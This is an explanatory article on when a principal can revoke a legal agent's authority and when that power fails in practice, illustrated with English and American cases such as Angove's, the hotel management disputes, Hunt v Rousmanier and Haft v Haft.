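# The principal's power to revoke an agent's authority, and when it stops working

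## What it means to revoke an agent's authority

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and whose acts can bind that principal in dealings with outsiders. Revocation is the principal's act of ending the agent's authority. In the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, a principal can generally revoke at any time, even after promising not to. Revocation may not achieve what the principal wanted, because the agent may keep acting or outsiders may not have heard that the authority has ended. The principal may also need the agent too badly to revoke at all.

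### Authority and its withdrawal

Suppose a woman owns a flour mill and employs a manager to buy grain and sell flour. When the manager orders ten tonnes of wheat in the mill's name, the owner owes the farmer the price, though she has never met him. The owner is the principal and the manager is her agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American agency law that judges consult but need not follow, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning that the manager owes the owner loyalty.

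The manager has actual authority to order the wheat if, when he orders it, he reasonably believes from what the owner has conveyed to him that she wants him to. His authority therefore depends on her present wishes as he understands them, whatever she wanted when she hired him. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was the reporter for the *Restatement*, calls the agent an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who take the place of the person they serve. The principal can give new instructions during the relationship, DeMott adds, and the agent must interpret them as the principal would now want. Once the owner tells the manager to buy no more wheat, he can no longer reasonably believe she wants him to.

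This explains why revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If a mill owner decides on Monday to revoke her manager's authority but doesn't tell him until Thursday, she must still pay for the wheat he orders on Wednesday. Authority can also end without revocation. The American Law Institute lists the death of either party, an agreement between them, and a change of circumstances from which the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For example, a manager who finds that the mill has burned down should conclude that the owner no longer wants him to buy grain.

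Dismissal is wider than revocation and means removing a person from a post or a supplier from a job. If the owner withdraws the manager's authority to buy but keeps him on to run the machinery, she has revoked his authority without dismissing him. If she dismisses a haulage firm that never had authority to sign anything for her, there is nothing to revoke.

### Power and right

Suppose the owner has hired the manager for two years and promised to leave his authority in place for that time, but changes her mind after six months. She has the power to end his actual authority by giving him notice, but she has no right to do so under the contract and owes him damages for breaking it. The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove’s PTY Limited* (2016) states that revocation ends the agent's authority even where the contract makes that authority irrevocable, and that the agent's remedy is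 a claim for damages. It traces this rule to the personal loyalty on which agency depends.

In that case the principal had both the power and the right. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, used an English company, D&D Wines, to sell its wine in the United Kingdom. Either side could end the contract on six months' notice, or immediately if certain events occurred, including the appointment of an administrator to run an insolvent company. D&D went into administration on 21 April 2012, and Angove's gave notice two days later. D&D's liquidators accepted that Angove's could end the contract but argued that D&D could still collect A$874,928.81 that two retailers owed for wine already sold. The court held that the notice had ended that authority immediately. If D&D had been solvent and Angove's had sent the same notice without six months' warning, the general rule would still have ended D&D's authority,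 but Angove's would have had to pay for the breach.

A power given as security is an exception. Its holder has authority to protect an interest of his own, as when a borrower lets a lender sell land to recover a debt. In other cases, the principal's power to revoke is hard to bargain away. DeMott observes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that agency law may give more effect to people's changes of mind than other bodies of law do. The agent can also renounce the role at any time, even in breach of contract. If the owner could not run the mill alone, the manager's power to leave may matter more than her power to remove him.

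### The lawyer's agent and the economist's agent

Economists use the word "agent" more broadly. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define agency as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some decisions to that person. The agent does not need the power to bind the principal to anyone. The agent has aims of his own and will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling study this problem between a company's shareholders and its managers, but they also find it in universities, cooperatives, government bodies and unions. The principal can reduce it with incentives and monitoring, but both cost money, and some loss usually remains.

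Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2003) compares how economists and lawyers approach agency. Economists ask how to give the agent reason to act well, while lawyers ask "how to mop up the damage when the agent has taken the wrong action". That damage typically falls on a third party such as a supplier or a customer. Rauterberg's *The Essential Roles of Agency Law* (2020) finds a sophisticated literature on agency costs (what principals and agents spend on keeping the agent in line, plus the loss that remains) but remarkably little scholarship on agency law. *Agency Theory* (2005), a review written for sociologists, describes how the economists' idea spread to business schools, political science, law and sociology.

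D&D Wines shows that the two senses can differ even within one firm's business. It sold some wine on behalf of Angove's, which made it an agent in law. It also bought wine from Angove's in its own right, which made it a customer, with no authority for Angove's to revoke. But Angove's relied on D&D to reach British shops in both roles, so an economist might well treat the whole arrangement as delegation.

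They also differ over control. In law, a person is an agent only if a principal has the right or power to control them. DeMott illustrates this with *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a California ballot measure claimed to act as the state's agents when they defended it in court. The US Supreme Court disagreed, in part because the sponsors "answer to no one". Jensen and Meckling's definition includes no such test. If a ruler delegates command of an army to a general, the general remains the ruler's agent in the economic sense even if the ruler could not remove him in practice, so the economic definition covers cases in which dismissal fails.

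Company heads are a borderline case. DeMott treats corporate officers, including chief executives, as agents of the company and excludes directors, while Rauterberg counts directors as agents too. But a board that hesitates to dismiss a chief executive is usually worried about running the company without him, and seldom about contracts he might sign the next morning. For that purpose he is an agent in the economist's sense, as ministers, generals and suppliers mostly are. A court can use a legal rule on when authority ends to decide who must pay for the wheat, but the rule is much less useful for predicting whether an army will obey a new commander.

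### Stopping an agent and influencing one beforehand

The power to revoke serves two purposes. It lets the principal stop the agent, as when the mill owner revokes her manager's authority and he buys no more grain for her. It also influences the agent before it is used. A manager who wants to keep his position has a reason to buy carefully as long as he believes he would lose it for buying carelessly. Rasmusen draws roughly this contrast between economists, who mostly study the influence beforehand, and lawyers, who mostly study the consequences afterwards.

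The prospect of dismissal influences the manager only if he expects the owner to notice bad work and act on it, and also expects to keep his job if he does well. If she has already promised that a cousin will take over in the spring whatever happens, fear of losing the job gives the manager no reason to take care over the winter's purchases.

Deterring an agent and being able to stop him are separate, and a principal may have one without the other. A manager who retires at the end of the month has little to lose, so the threat of dismissal barely deters him, though the owner can still end his authority with a telephone call. If the owner has nobody else able to run the mill, she may be unable to dismiss him, but a manager who does not know this may behave well for years. An agent's good conduct is therefore weak evidence that the principal could stop him. The prospect of dismissal can also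 work against the principal, since a manager who expects to go may use his remaining weeks to make himself hard to replace.

### Four conditions for revocation to work

Revocation can stop an agent at a cost the principal will accept only if four conditions hold. First, the principal must learn of a reason to revoke. Second, the principal must be legally and mentally able to revoke. Third, the agent must stop acting, and outsiders must stop dealing with the agent. Fourth, the principal must be able to bear the cost. This four-part grouping is the reference's own. Lawyers treat capacity and notice under separate doctrines, and economists have more to say about information and cost.

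Principals have difficulty learning that something is wrong because agents often report on their own work. The mill's manager, for example, keeps the books in which his own overpayments would appear. The law therefore requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's tasks. DeMott cites *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), in which a Delaware court held that Yahoo's chief executive may have breached her duties in hiring a second-in-command. She had allegedly departed from the board's directives and withheld material information about changes to that person's pay. This duty helps a principal to recover afterwards, but it is less useful to a principal who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so principals also pay for monitoring.

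A principal can lose the ability to revoke an agent's authority without anyone noticing. If the mill owner loses capacity through dementia, the American Law Institute's rule ends the manager's authority only once he has notice that the loss is permanent or that she has been formally ruled incapacitated. Until then, he may go on buying and selling for a principal who can no longer judge his work. A written instrument can also extend an agent's authority through the principal's incapacity. People sign such documents so that somebody can pay their bills when they no longer can, but the agent's powers then continue when the principal is least able to supervise their use. An organisation faces a comparable difficulty when its board is divided and cannot agree to act.

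After a valid revocation, the principal still has to deal with the agent and with outsiders. The agent has a duty to act only within his actual authority, but a former manager who still has the keys and the order book can break that duty, and customers may not know that the owner has revoked his authority. Rasmusen gives the example of a head office that tells a customer its sales manager can sell flour without confirmation, and later withdraws that authority without telling the customer. The manager's sales still bind the firm because he has apparent authority, which rests on what the principal has led the outsider to believe. Apparent authority ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority, so the mill owner should write to her customers as well as to her manager.

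Outsiders may not know that a principal has restricted an agent's authority. In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1892), which Rasmusen sets out at length, a man named Humble transferred his beer-house in Stockton-on-Tees to a firm of brewers and stayed on as their manager, with his name still over the door. The brewers had forbidden him to buy anything for the business except bottled ales and mineral waters, but over some years he ordered cigars, Bovril and other goods from a supplier who gave credit to him alone. The supplier later sued the brewers and won £22 12s. 6d. for the cigars and Bovril. The brewers had limited Humble's authority, not revoked it, but a private revocation creates the same practical problem, because a stranger who sees business going on as usual does not learn of it. A principal who pays in such a case can in theory recover the money from the agent, but Rasmusen points out that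 the agent is ordinarily too poor to pay or too hard to sue, sometimes because he has fled.

The principal must also consider the dismissal cost, meaning everything she could lose by dismissing the agent. It includes damages for breach, which are often a modest part of the total, the expense of transferring the work, the risk of a less able replacement, and any harm the outgoing agent can do. DeMott mentions an Australian case, *Lifeplan*, in which two senior employees lined up business for a rival while still in their jobs, then resigned and took the customer lists with them. They had not been dismissed, but an employee facing dismissal could do the same. A principal who expects to lose more by dismissing a bad agent than by keeping him has good reason to keep him, even though she has the legal power to dismiss him.

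How much the threat of dismissal influences an agent depends on what the agent believes about these same conditions. If the manager thinks the owner will never see the accounts, or that she could not do without him, the threat has little effect on him, even if he is wrong.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Judges decide whether an agent's authority had ended and who bears the loss, so their decisions are the best evidence on the legal power to revoke. They seldom hear about principals who never dared to use it, because no lawsuit follows. An economist can use a formal model to work out under which assumptions the threat of dismissal disciplines an agent and under which it provokes one, but needs observations to learn how often those assumptions hold. Experimenters can vary the threat and keep everything else fixed, but usually with small stakes and short relationships. Data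 from real workplaces involve real livelihoods, but it is harder to separate the effect of fearing dismissal from the effects of everything else that changes at the same time. Case histories are almost the only direct evidence on generals who turn on their rulers. They can show who knew what and who moved first, but not how common such failures are, because historians have much less to write about when a commander gives up his post peacefully.

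## How courts treat revocation in breach of contract

Under a long-standing rule, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to. In the Angove's case, the UK Supreme Court cited a 1797 judgment in which Lord Kenyon called powers of attorney (written grants of authority to act for someone) "revocable from their nature". Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* states the same rule for the United States.

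### Why D&D's commission did not save its authority

In the dispute between Angove's and the liquidators of its insolvent agent, D&D Wines, the High Court found for Angove's, the Court of Appeal for the liquidators, and the Supreme Court for Angove's (UKSC Blog, *Case Comment*, 2016).

D&D collected the price of the wine from retailers, kept its commission and passed the rest to Angove's. It also had to pay Angove's within 90 days of shipment even if the retailer had not yet paid. The Court of Appeal inferred from these terms that D&D was meant to keep collecting after the contract ended, and held that the parties' agreement overrode the general rule. Lord Sumption, who gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment, said that such an agreement could not by itself make the authority irrevocable. The parties must also have intended the authority to secure a debt owed to the agent or a property interest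 of the agent's own.

An agent's hope of earning future commission never meets that test. Authority to collect from customers could secure commission already earned, which is a debt, if the parties clearly meant it to. Lord Sumption found no sign that Angove's and D&D did. They had described collection as D&D's responsibility, customers were free to pay Angove's directly, and Angove's would then have owed D&D its commission anyway. The parties had also agreed that either could end the contract at once if the other became insolvent, which would have given Angove's little protection if an insolvent D&D could still collect its money. D&D's commission was 5 per cent, or about A$44,000 on the unpaid invoices. If D&D's authority had survived, Angove's would have had to claim the remaining A$831,000 or so as an unsecured creditor of an insolvent company.

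### Two reasons for the rule

Judges usually justify the rule by the personal loyalty that an agent owes. In *Frith v Frith* (1906), Lord Atkinson reasoned that letting an agent carry on after revocation would enforce a relationship that courts do not enforce. The same rationale explains the exception for authority given as security. When the parties give the agent a financial stake beyond his pay, they compromise his loyalty, and Lord Sumption concluded that the reason for refusing to enforce his authority then no longer applies.

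The argument is stronger for a family solicitor than for a hotel company with thousands of staff, whose loyalty is hardly personal. American judges have added that a court that ordered the relationship to continue would have to judge how well the agent was performing, and would force people who had fallen out to work together. They also cite the US Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude, which fits these cases badly because it protects workers who want to leave, and here the agent wants to stay.

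DeMott gives a different reason, which is that an agent exists to carry out what the principal wants now. She discusses a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for her consent, and years later he does ask.

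If the wife were simply her husband's agent, the common law would favour the older man. That does not show that he is wiser or that his wife should break her promise. People often have good reason to bind their later selves, and contract law usually lets them. But the younger man can also bind himself by giving the land away once he owns it, or by transferring it to trustees who do not take his orders. An agent stays under the principal's control, so people who want to give up control need a different legal arrangement.

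This reason applies to companies better than the argument from loyalty does, because a company also needs to be able to run its own business. But a company's present wishes are those of whoever now controls it. When a buyer takes over a hotel along with its management contract and then revokes the manager's authority, the buyer is rejecting a bargain the previous owner made, not changing its own mind.

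### What the agent recovers

The California Supreme Court has held that a principal who revokes an agent's authority without the right to do so is liable for the "direct and proximate" damages. Courts usually try to put the agent in the position he would have been in had the contract been performed, so he recovers the fees he lost minus the costs he avoided.

DeMott uses the example of a menagerie; the figures here are invented. Suppose its owner hires an agent for ten years at £100,000 a year, and the agent spends £60,000 a year on staff and travel to do the work. The owner revokes at the end of year five. The agent loses £500,000 in fees but saves £300,000 in costs, so his loss is £200,000. If he uses the freed time to earn a profit of £15,000 a year elsewhere, his loss falls by £75,000 to £125,000. A court may also discount the award because the agent receives now what he would have earned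 over five years. At 5 per cent a year, with payments at the end of each year, the £125,000 becomes about £108,000.

Now suppose the agent finds no other work, and the owner can hire an equally good replacement for £70,000 a year. Ignoring discounting, keeping the agent for the remaining five years costs £500,000. The owner can still revoke his authority at any time, but dismissing him costs £550,000, with £350,000 going to the replacement and £200,000 to damages. She should therefore keep him unless his faults cost her more than £10,000 a year.

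Damages for revocation rise less than proportionally with the years left on the contract, because future earnings are discounted to their present value. A manager who nets $1 million a year and has 43 years to run would lose $43 million, but at a discount rate of 8 per cent that loss is worth about $12 million today. According to McCarthy (2013), in *Hotel Management Agreement Termination Disputes*, hotel managers typically claim roughly the present value of their expected future fees, since most of their contracts exclude punitive and consequential damages.

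### Hotel owners and their managers

American courts have had difficulty applying the rule to hotel management contracts. A hotel's owner is often an investor that hires a chain to run the hotel under the chain's brand for decades. Robert Woolley and Charles Sweeney managed partnerships that owned 22 hotels under the Embassy Suites name, 17 of which Embassy also managed. In December 1989 the partnerships accused Embassy of overspending its budgets at nine hotels. Embassy had the right to insist on arbitration, and it persuaded a trial judge to bar the owners from removing it until the arbitrators had decided. Embassy had to post a $4.35 million bond.

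The California Court of Appeal reversed the order on three grounds (Smith, 1991, *Woolley v. Embassy Suites, Inc*). First, the contracts described Embassy as the owners' agent, and the owners kept real control, including approval of the annual budget, so they had the power to revoke Embassy's authority no matter what they had promised. Second, the contracts were for personal services, which courts will not compel. Third, damages were an adequate remedy, because the loss could be estimated from Embassy's fee of 5 per cent of gross revenue, the years left on each contract and each hotel's trading record. One of Embassy's executives had estimated the lost income for each hotel.

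Embassy argued that it had its own interest in hotels bearing its name. The court held that neither the fee nor the benefit to the brand's reputation gave it a property interest in the hotels, and noted that other companies managed some of the Embassy hotels in the same group. Industry lawyers took the ruling for a "one-off, quirky decision", according to eHotelier's *Hotel management agreements and the confusing agency cases*.

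In 1987 Marriott took over the management of a San Diego hotel for a 60-year term. Its lawyer had negotiated a clause making the agency "coupled with an interest", the old phrase for authority given as security, and Marriott affiliates put $23 million into the owners' partnerships through loans and capital contributions. When the owners tried to end the contracts, the trial judge looked at the arrangement as a whole and found that Marriott's investment made its authority irrevocable.

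In *Pacific Landmark Hotel, Ltd. v. Marriott Hotels, Inc*, Huffman (1993) reversed the trial judge for the Court of Appeal. For the agency to be irrevocable, the same person had to hold both the power and the interest, but one Marriott subsidiary managed the hotel and others had advanced the money. The wording of the clause did not help Marriott, because the parties' intentions affect whether the owner can revoke without paying damages, but not its power to revoke. In *Government Guarantee Fund v Hyatt* (1996), a federal appeals court also allowed the owner of a resort in the US Virgin Islands to remove its manager.

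The dispute over the Eden Roc hotel in Miami Beach reached a similar result by a different legal route. The owner sued Marriott in New York in April 2012, alleging mismanagement. According to Kelley Drye's *New York Appeals Court Limits Ability To Enforce Hotel Management Contracts*, the owner acted in the early hours of 14 October, while the case was pending. Marriott went to court to stop what it called extra-judicial attempts to oust it, and the trial judge granted an injunction in November. The owner's lawyers, Pryor Cashman, said the contract could have run for another 43 years.

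The following March, the New York Appellate Division lifted the injunction in *Marriott Intl., Inc. v Eden Roc, LLLP* (2013). It held that a contract giving the manager discretion over nearly every aspect of the hotel was a classic personal services contract, which no court should enforce by injunction. It added, without needing to decide the point, that Marriott was not the owner's agent, because the owner had too little control over it.

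If the owner keeps control, the manager is an agent and the owner can revoke the manager's authority. A manager that takes control may escape agency law, but its work then looks like a personal service, so the owner can still remove it.

### Contracts written to keep the manager in place

Managers tried several ways around these decisions. McCarthy reports that some contracts said the manager was not an agent, but courts looked at how the parties dealt with each other. A manager could also buy a small share of the hotel or pay the owner a sum up front, known as key money, in the hope of acquiring a real interest. When McCarthy wrote, no court applying agency law had yet found that a hotel manager had such an interest, so nobody knew how large a stake would be enough.

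Accor managed the Novotel in Times Square under a contract that cited *Woolley* and *Pacific Landmark* by name and in which both sides gave up any power to terminate recognised in either case. M&C, which had bought the hotel in 2014, found problems with Accor's accounts and spending and demanded $3.2 million. Accor paid, then sued to recover the money and to have a court decide whether Accor was in default. In December 2019, while that case was pending, M&C revoked Accor's authority. It later claimed at least $10 million for Accor's alleged breaches.

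In *M&C N.Y. (Times Sq.), LLC v Accor Mgt. US Inc*, Sherwood (2021), a New York trial judge, accepted that a principal always has the power to revoke. But he held that M&C, the owner, could not revoke without consequences because it had ignored the contract's procedure, under which a pending court case suspended the right to terminate, and he dismissed its whole complaint. M&C had warned that such a ruling would trap owners with faithless managers unless they gave up their claims. The decision is unpublished and from a trial court, but it shows a risk that the damages calculation leaves out. An owner who revokes in the wrong way may lose its own case against the manager and still have to defend against the manager's.

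### Maryland changes the remedy

Hotel managers also lobbied for new legislation, and Maryland passed it. Under the state's commercial code, a court can order specific performance of a hotel management agreement, which requires the owner to keep to it, even if the manager is the owner's agent. The statute can also apply to hotels outside Maryland if the parties choose Maryland law in their contract. McCarthy noted in October 2013 that no court had yet tested the statute.

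The first test involved another hotel near Times Square, the InterContinental, which IHG managed under a contract governed by Maryland law. IHG sued to stop the owner from terminating the contract. According to Arnold & Porter's *New York Court Says Hotel Management Agreement Is Not a Personal Services* (2018), IHG argued that the contract was not for personal services because the owner had kept substantial control over how IHG ran the hotel. The judge agreed. In *Woolley* the owners' control had helped make the manager a revocable agent, but under the Maryland statute agency was no longer an obstacle to enforcement. The judge let the claim for specific performance proceed and barred termination until the case was over. She refused a permanent injunction because it would have removed the owner's contractual right to terminate if IHG defaulted.

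In *IHG Mgt. (Maryland) LLC v West 44th St. Hotel LLC* (2018), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, explained why the manager, IHG, should stay while the case continued. If the owner removed IHG and IHG then proved that it had not defaulted, IHG could not go back and manage the hotel for the months it had missed. She thought this harm outweighed the harm to the owner of working with IHG for a few more months. In July 2018, the New York Appellate Division upheld both the claim and the temporary order in *IHG Management (Maryland) LLC v. West 44th St. Hotel LLC*.

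Weil's *The Midnight Raid Revisited* treats the case as part of a return to a more nuanced approach in New York, where the Eden Roc ruling had left managers little chance of preventing termination. Owners have won at least once since. In January 2022, a Maryland county court dismissed IHG's claim for specific performance in a dispute over a Pittsburgh hotel and let the owner seek rescission, which undoes a contract instead of ending it early. According to Akerman's *Leisure Law Insider* (2023), this was the only Maryland court that had declined to apply the statute, and its decision is unpublished. An owner who signs under Maryland law therefore risks losing the practical use of its power to revoke, which it would keep almost anywhere else in the United States.

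### The managers' case

Forrest Hainline, a litigator at the law firm Goodwin Procter, argues in a column for CoStar that the *Woolley* cases apply a rule fit for "the ownership of a cow in the 17th century" to a modern business. In many luxury hotels, the manager has full control for terms that can exceed 80 years, and arbitrators decide if the owner rejects the annual plan. The manager also brings trademarks and trade secrets, which courts protect as property. Some contracts promise it "quiet enjoyment", a term from leases that protects a tenant's possession against the landlord. On this view, the manager is more like a tenant with a long lease than a steward, and the owner should not be able to evict it overnight.

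The Eden Roc judges shared his doubt that such a manager is an agent, but they still refused an injunction. His property argument also has a gap, because a chain that loses one hotel still owns its trademark. The comparison with a lease would be stronger if the manager paid rent and bore the losses, but usually the owner pays the manager and is the first to lose money when the hotel does badly.

The managers' better argument is that damages may not fully compensate them. McCarthy notes that an award may miss the loss of a prized location, harm to the brand and the cost of litigation. The company that owns the hotel may also be unable to pay. She mentions one remedy under discussion, a guarantee of damages from a party able to pay. The owner could still revoke, and the managers would be more likely to collect what they were owed. This seems better than forcing the two to run a hotel together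 for another forty years.

Damages for revoking authority in breach of contract can be large. A hotel owner in San Francisco ended Virgin Hotels' 20-year contract in April 2020, about a year after the hotel opened, without alleging a default. A summary by the legal research service Midpage (2024) reports that the trial court awarded $9.7 million and that the appeal court confirmed both the owner's power to terminate and its liability for doing so.

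### Customers who have not heard

Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement*, apparent authority can outlast revocation. In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), Solomon owned a jeweller's shop that his nephew managed. The nephew regularly ordered stock from Summers, and Solomon paid. After leaving the job, the nephew obtained more jewellery from Summers in his uncle's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay because he had never told Summers that his nephew no longer acted for him.

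A hotel owner who removes a manager overnight runs the same risk with every supplier that took the manager's orders on the owner's account. To warn these suppliers quickly, the owner needs a list of them, and the manager may be the only one who has it.

### Payments to commercial agents

In the European Union, a principal may have to pay the agent even when it ends the contract lawfully. The Commercial Agents Directive of 1986 protects self-employed agents who have continuing authority to negotiate the sale or purchase of goods. Its drafters were concerned about agents who spend years building up customers, whom the principal then keeps after ending the contract.

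Member states can choose between two kinds of payment. Under the indemnity system, the agent receives a fair sum if he brought in new customers or greatly increased trade with existing ones, and the principal still gains substantially from those customers. The sum cannot exceed one year's average pay, normally calculated over the previous five years. Under the compensation system, the agent recovers the damage that the end of the relationship causes him, with no such cap. The agent generally gets nothing if the principal ended the contract over a default serious enough to justify immediate termination, or if he resigned without a reason the directive accepts, such as illness or age. The parties cannot agree to terms less favourable to the agent before the contract ends.

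Unlike the damages in the menagerie example, these payments can be due even if the principal has broken no promise. The directive leaves the principal free to dismiss the agent, but dismissing a good agent costs more than dismissing a poor one because the payment grows with the business the agent has built.

### Owners who never revoke

Almost every owner in these cases had already revoked or was trying to. The decisions don't cover owners who sold the hotel, paid the manager to leave quietly, or kept a bad manager because of the likely damages. Some disputes also go to arbitration, which is usually private. Lawyers also encourage caution. One writing for eHotelier warns that damages may be "very substantial" and that no owner should terminate without expert advice on the alternatives.

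Hainline noticed that more than ten years had passed without a new decision in the *Woolley* line, while the leading companies' management contracts had more than tripled. He concluded that the industry had come to accept that managers have substantial interests in the hotels they run. But there would also have been no new decisions if owners had been satisfied with their managers, or had wanted to revoke but decided they could not afford it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the owners' records of dismissals they considered and abandoned.

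## Authority that the principal cannot withdraw

A lender can make its authority to act for a borrower irrevocable with a single document, and shareholders can similarly give someone else irrevocable authority to vote their shares. Hotel managers have mostly failed to make their authority irrevocable. A person who signs a durable power of attorney may later lose the mental capacity to revoke it. Legislatures have sometimes barred a president from dismissing officials at will.

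### A lender who may sell the borrower's lorry

Suppose the mill owner borrows £20,000 from a neighbour for a year. When she takes the money, she signs a document, described as irrevocable, that allows him to sell her delivery lorry in her name if she fails to repay. He can keep what she owes him from the sale price and must give her the rest. Until he sells the lorry, she still owns and drives it.

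The document looks like any other grant of authority, but the neighbour holds it as security in case she becomes unwilling to pay, rather than to carry out her wishes. If she could revoke it, she could do so the day before the debt fell due, leaving him with only an unsecured claim, which is worth little if she is insolvent. That risk might lead him to charge her more or refuse to lend, so she also benefits from being unable to revoke it.

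The American Law Institute distinguishes a power given as security from an agent's actual authority, although both are created in the same form. The power must protect a title to property or secure a duty other than those a principal owes an agent as such. The principal must grant it when the title or duty arises, or in return for something of value. The power ends if the principal performs the secured duty, for example by repaying a loan. It also ends if using it becomes illegal or impossible, for example because the lorry to be sold burns, or if the holder gives it up. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the principal cannot revoke the power, and it continues even if one of them loses capacity.

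### Hunt and the two ships

In January 1820 Lewis Rousmanier asked Hunt for a loan of $1,450 and offered him a mortgage on his interest in the brig *Nereus*, which was at sea. A lawyer advised them to use a power of attorney instead, which he thought was just as secure and would not require changing the ship's papers. The document allowed Hunt to sell three-quarters of the brig if Rousmanier did not repay. In March Hunt lent another $700 against the schooner *Industry* on similar terms. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid only $200. When the ships returned, Hunt took possession of them and tried to sell Rousmanier's interest, but the administrators of the estate forbade it.

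In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), Rousmanier had given Hunt a power to sell his ships in return for a loan. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court held that Rousmanier could not have revoked the power during his life, because he had bound himself in return for the loan, but that the power ended when he died. Hunt could sell only in Rousmanier's name, and Marshall thought it absurd for a dead man to convey a ship. The power would have survived if it had been "coupled with an interest", which Marshall took to mean an interest in the ships themselves rather than in the money from selling them. If Hunt had received title to the ships along with the power, he could have sold them in his own name even after Rousmanier's death.

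Both men, however, had misunderstood the law, and Marshall was unwilling to say that a court of equity, which can grant relief where the strict rules of law give none, could not help Hunt. The Court therefore reversed the dismissal of his claim and sent the case back so that the administrators could answer it.

### The English test

The UK Supreme Court applied two conditions in the Angove's case. The parties must agree that the authority is irrevocable, and they must intend it to secure a debt owed to the agent or the agent's own property interest. Section 4(1) of the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 also contains these conditions.

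The second condition goes back to *Walsh v Whitcomb* (1797), in which a debtor had granted a power of attorney solely so that the holder could recover an existing debt. In *Smart v Sandars* (1848), a factor who sold grain for his principal had also advanced the principal money, and claimed that this made his authority to sell irrevocable. He lost because he had made the advances after his appointment and independently of it. A court can infer that the parties meant the authority to be irrevocable, but not merely because the agent is also a creditor.

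Lord Sumption rejected a narrower view in a standard textbook. *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency* confines the exception to authority that exists for the holder's own benefit. The grain factor was doing real work for his principal, yet Lord Sumption thought the factor would clearly have won if the authority had secured his advances. Lord Sumption left aside a few cases that fit neither view, calling their results convenient without trying to explain them. For instance, a bidder at a land auction cannot withdraw the auctioneer's authority to sign the memorandum of sale on his behalf once his bid is accepted.

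### One loan under three tests

As long as the mill owner is alive and has not repaid the loan, a letter to the neighbour revoking his power to sell the lorry has no effect under any of the three tests. Marshall's requirement of an interest in the thing itself does not help her, because he applied it only to whether a power survives the principal's death.

Suppose instead that she dies before repaying. Under Marshall's test the neighbour loses the power, because he never owned any part of the lorry. He can still claim the debt from her estate, along with her other creditors. Under the *Restatement* he keeps the power, because her death does not end the debt that the power secures. The English answer is less certain from *Angove's* alone, because that case did not involve a death. But Lord Sumption said that such authority is irrevocable for as long as the interest lasts, which favours the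 neighbour.

Now suppose the neighbour is a dealer who has lent nothing and will earn 10 per cent for selling the lorry. She can revoke his authority under every test. Marshall would say the dealer has an interest only in the proceeds, and in England the hope of commission is not enough. The result is the same under the *Restatement*, because a duty to pay an agent for his work is part of the agency. The tests may give different results again once he has sold the lorry and she owes him the commission. In England, his authority to collect the price could secure that debt if the parties clearly intended it to. Read literally, the *Restatement* seems to rule this out, because it excludes duties that are incident to agency.

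The lender and the holder of the power may also be different people. If the neighbour holds the power for his sister, who lent the £20,000, the *Restatement* protects it, because a power given as security can benefit a third person. The English test, as Lord Sumption states it, requires the agent to have an interest of his own, so the sister would do better to hold the power herself. Marshall would have let a power held for someone else's benefit survive only if its holder had also received title to the property. Marriott had similarly separated the power from the interest in San Diego.

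The *Restatement*'s rule on death seems the best of the three. Marshall's rule follows from the form of a conveyance and has little to do with why a lender takes a lorry as security. The lender worries at least as much that the borrower will die insolvent as that she will change her mind.

### Irrevocable proxies and the Haft family

A proxy is a shareholder's grant of authority to someone else to vote her shares. She can normally revoke it at any time. Under section 212(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, she can make a proxy irrevocable by stating so in it if the holder has a sufficient interest, but it stays irrevocable only as long as that interest lasts. An official report in a 1933 Delaware case had suggested that the interest had to be in the shares themselves. In 1967 the legislature added that an interest in the corporation generally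 could be enough.

Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Determines When A Proxy Is Irrevocable* describes a 2017 decision, *Zohar II v. FSAR Holdings*, under which a proxy is irrevocable only if the person who holds it also holds the interest that supports it.

In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered whether a chief executive's job is a sufficient interest to make a proxy irrevocable. Herbert Haft had founded Dart Group and run it since 1960. In July 1993, during a bitter family dispute that included the end of his marriage, he sold his younger son Ronald 57 per cent of the company's voting shares for $13.8 million. Ronald paid $2.8 million in cash and gave his father a twenty-year promissory note for the rest. Ronald also gave him an irrevocable proxy, for life, to vote the shares. Herbert could therefore keep choosing the board that would decide whether he kept his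 job, even if a divorce court divided the proceeds of the sale.

Father and son soon fell out, and in June 1995 Ronald wrote to revoke the proxy. Chancellor William Allen held that he could not. The shares were security for the unpaid note, and both sides accepted that a security interest in the shares would make the proxy irrevocable. Ronald argued that he could revoke it once he had paid the note. Allen rejected this too, reasoning that Herbert's position as chief executive was a sufficient interest on its own. He relied on the 1967 amendment and on similar decisions from Michigan in 1947 and Pennsylvania in 1951.

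### Votes that protect the manager's own job

Allen thought the rule he had just applied was "mischievous". A shareholder who votes her own shares gains or loses with the company, but a manager who votes someone else's shares may care more about his salary. In Allen's example, the holder of a controlling proxy demands payment before he will elect a board that would choose the best investments.

Suppose a merger would raise a company's value by $10 million but cost its chief executive a job worth $3 million to him. If he owns 57 per cent of the company, he gains $5.7 million on his shares and should vote for the merger. If he has sold the shares but kept the votes, he only loses the $3 million, so he should vote against it unless someone pays him at least that much. An ordinary proxy would not cause this problem for long, because the new owner of the shares could revoke it.

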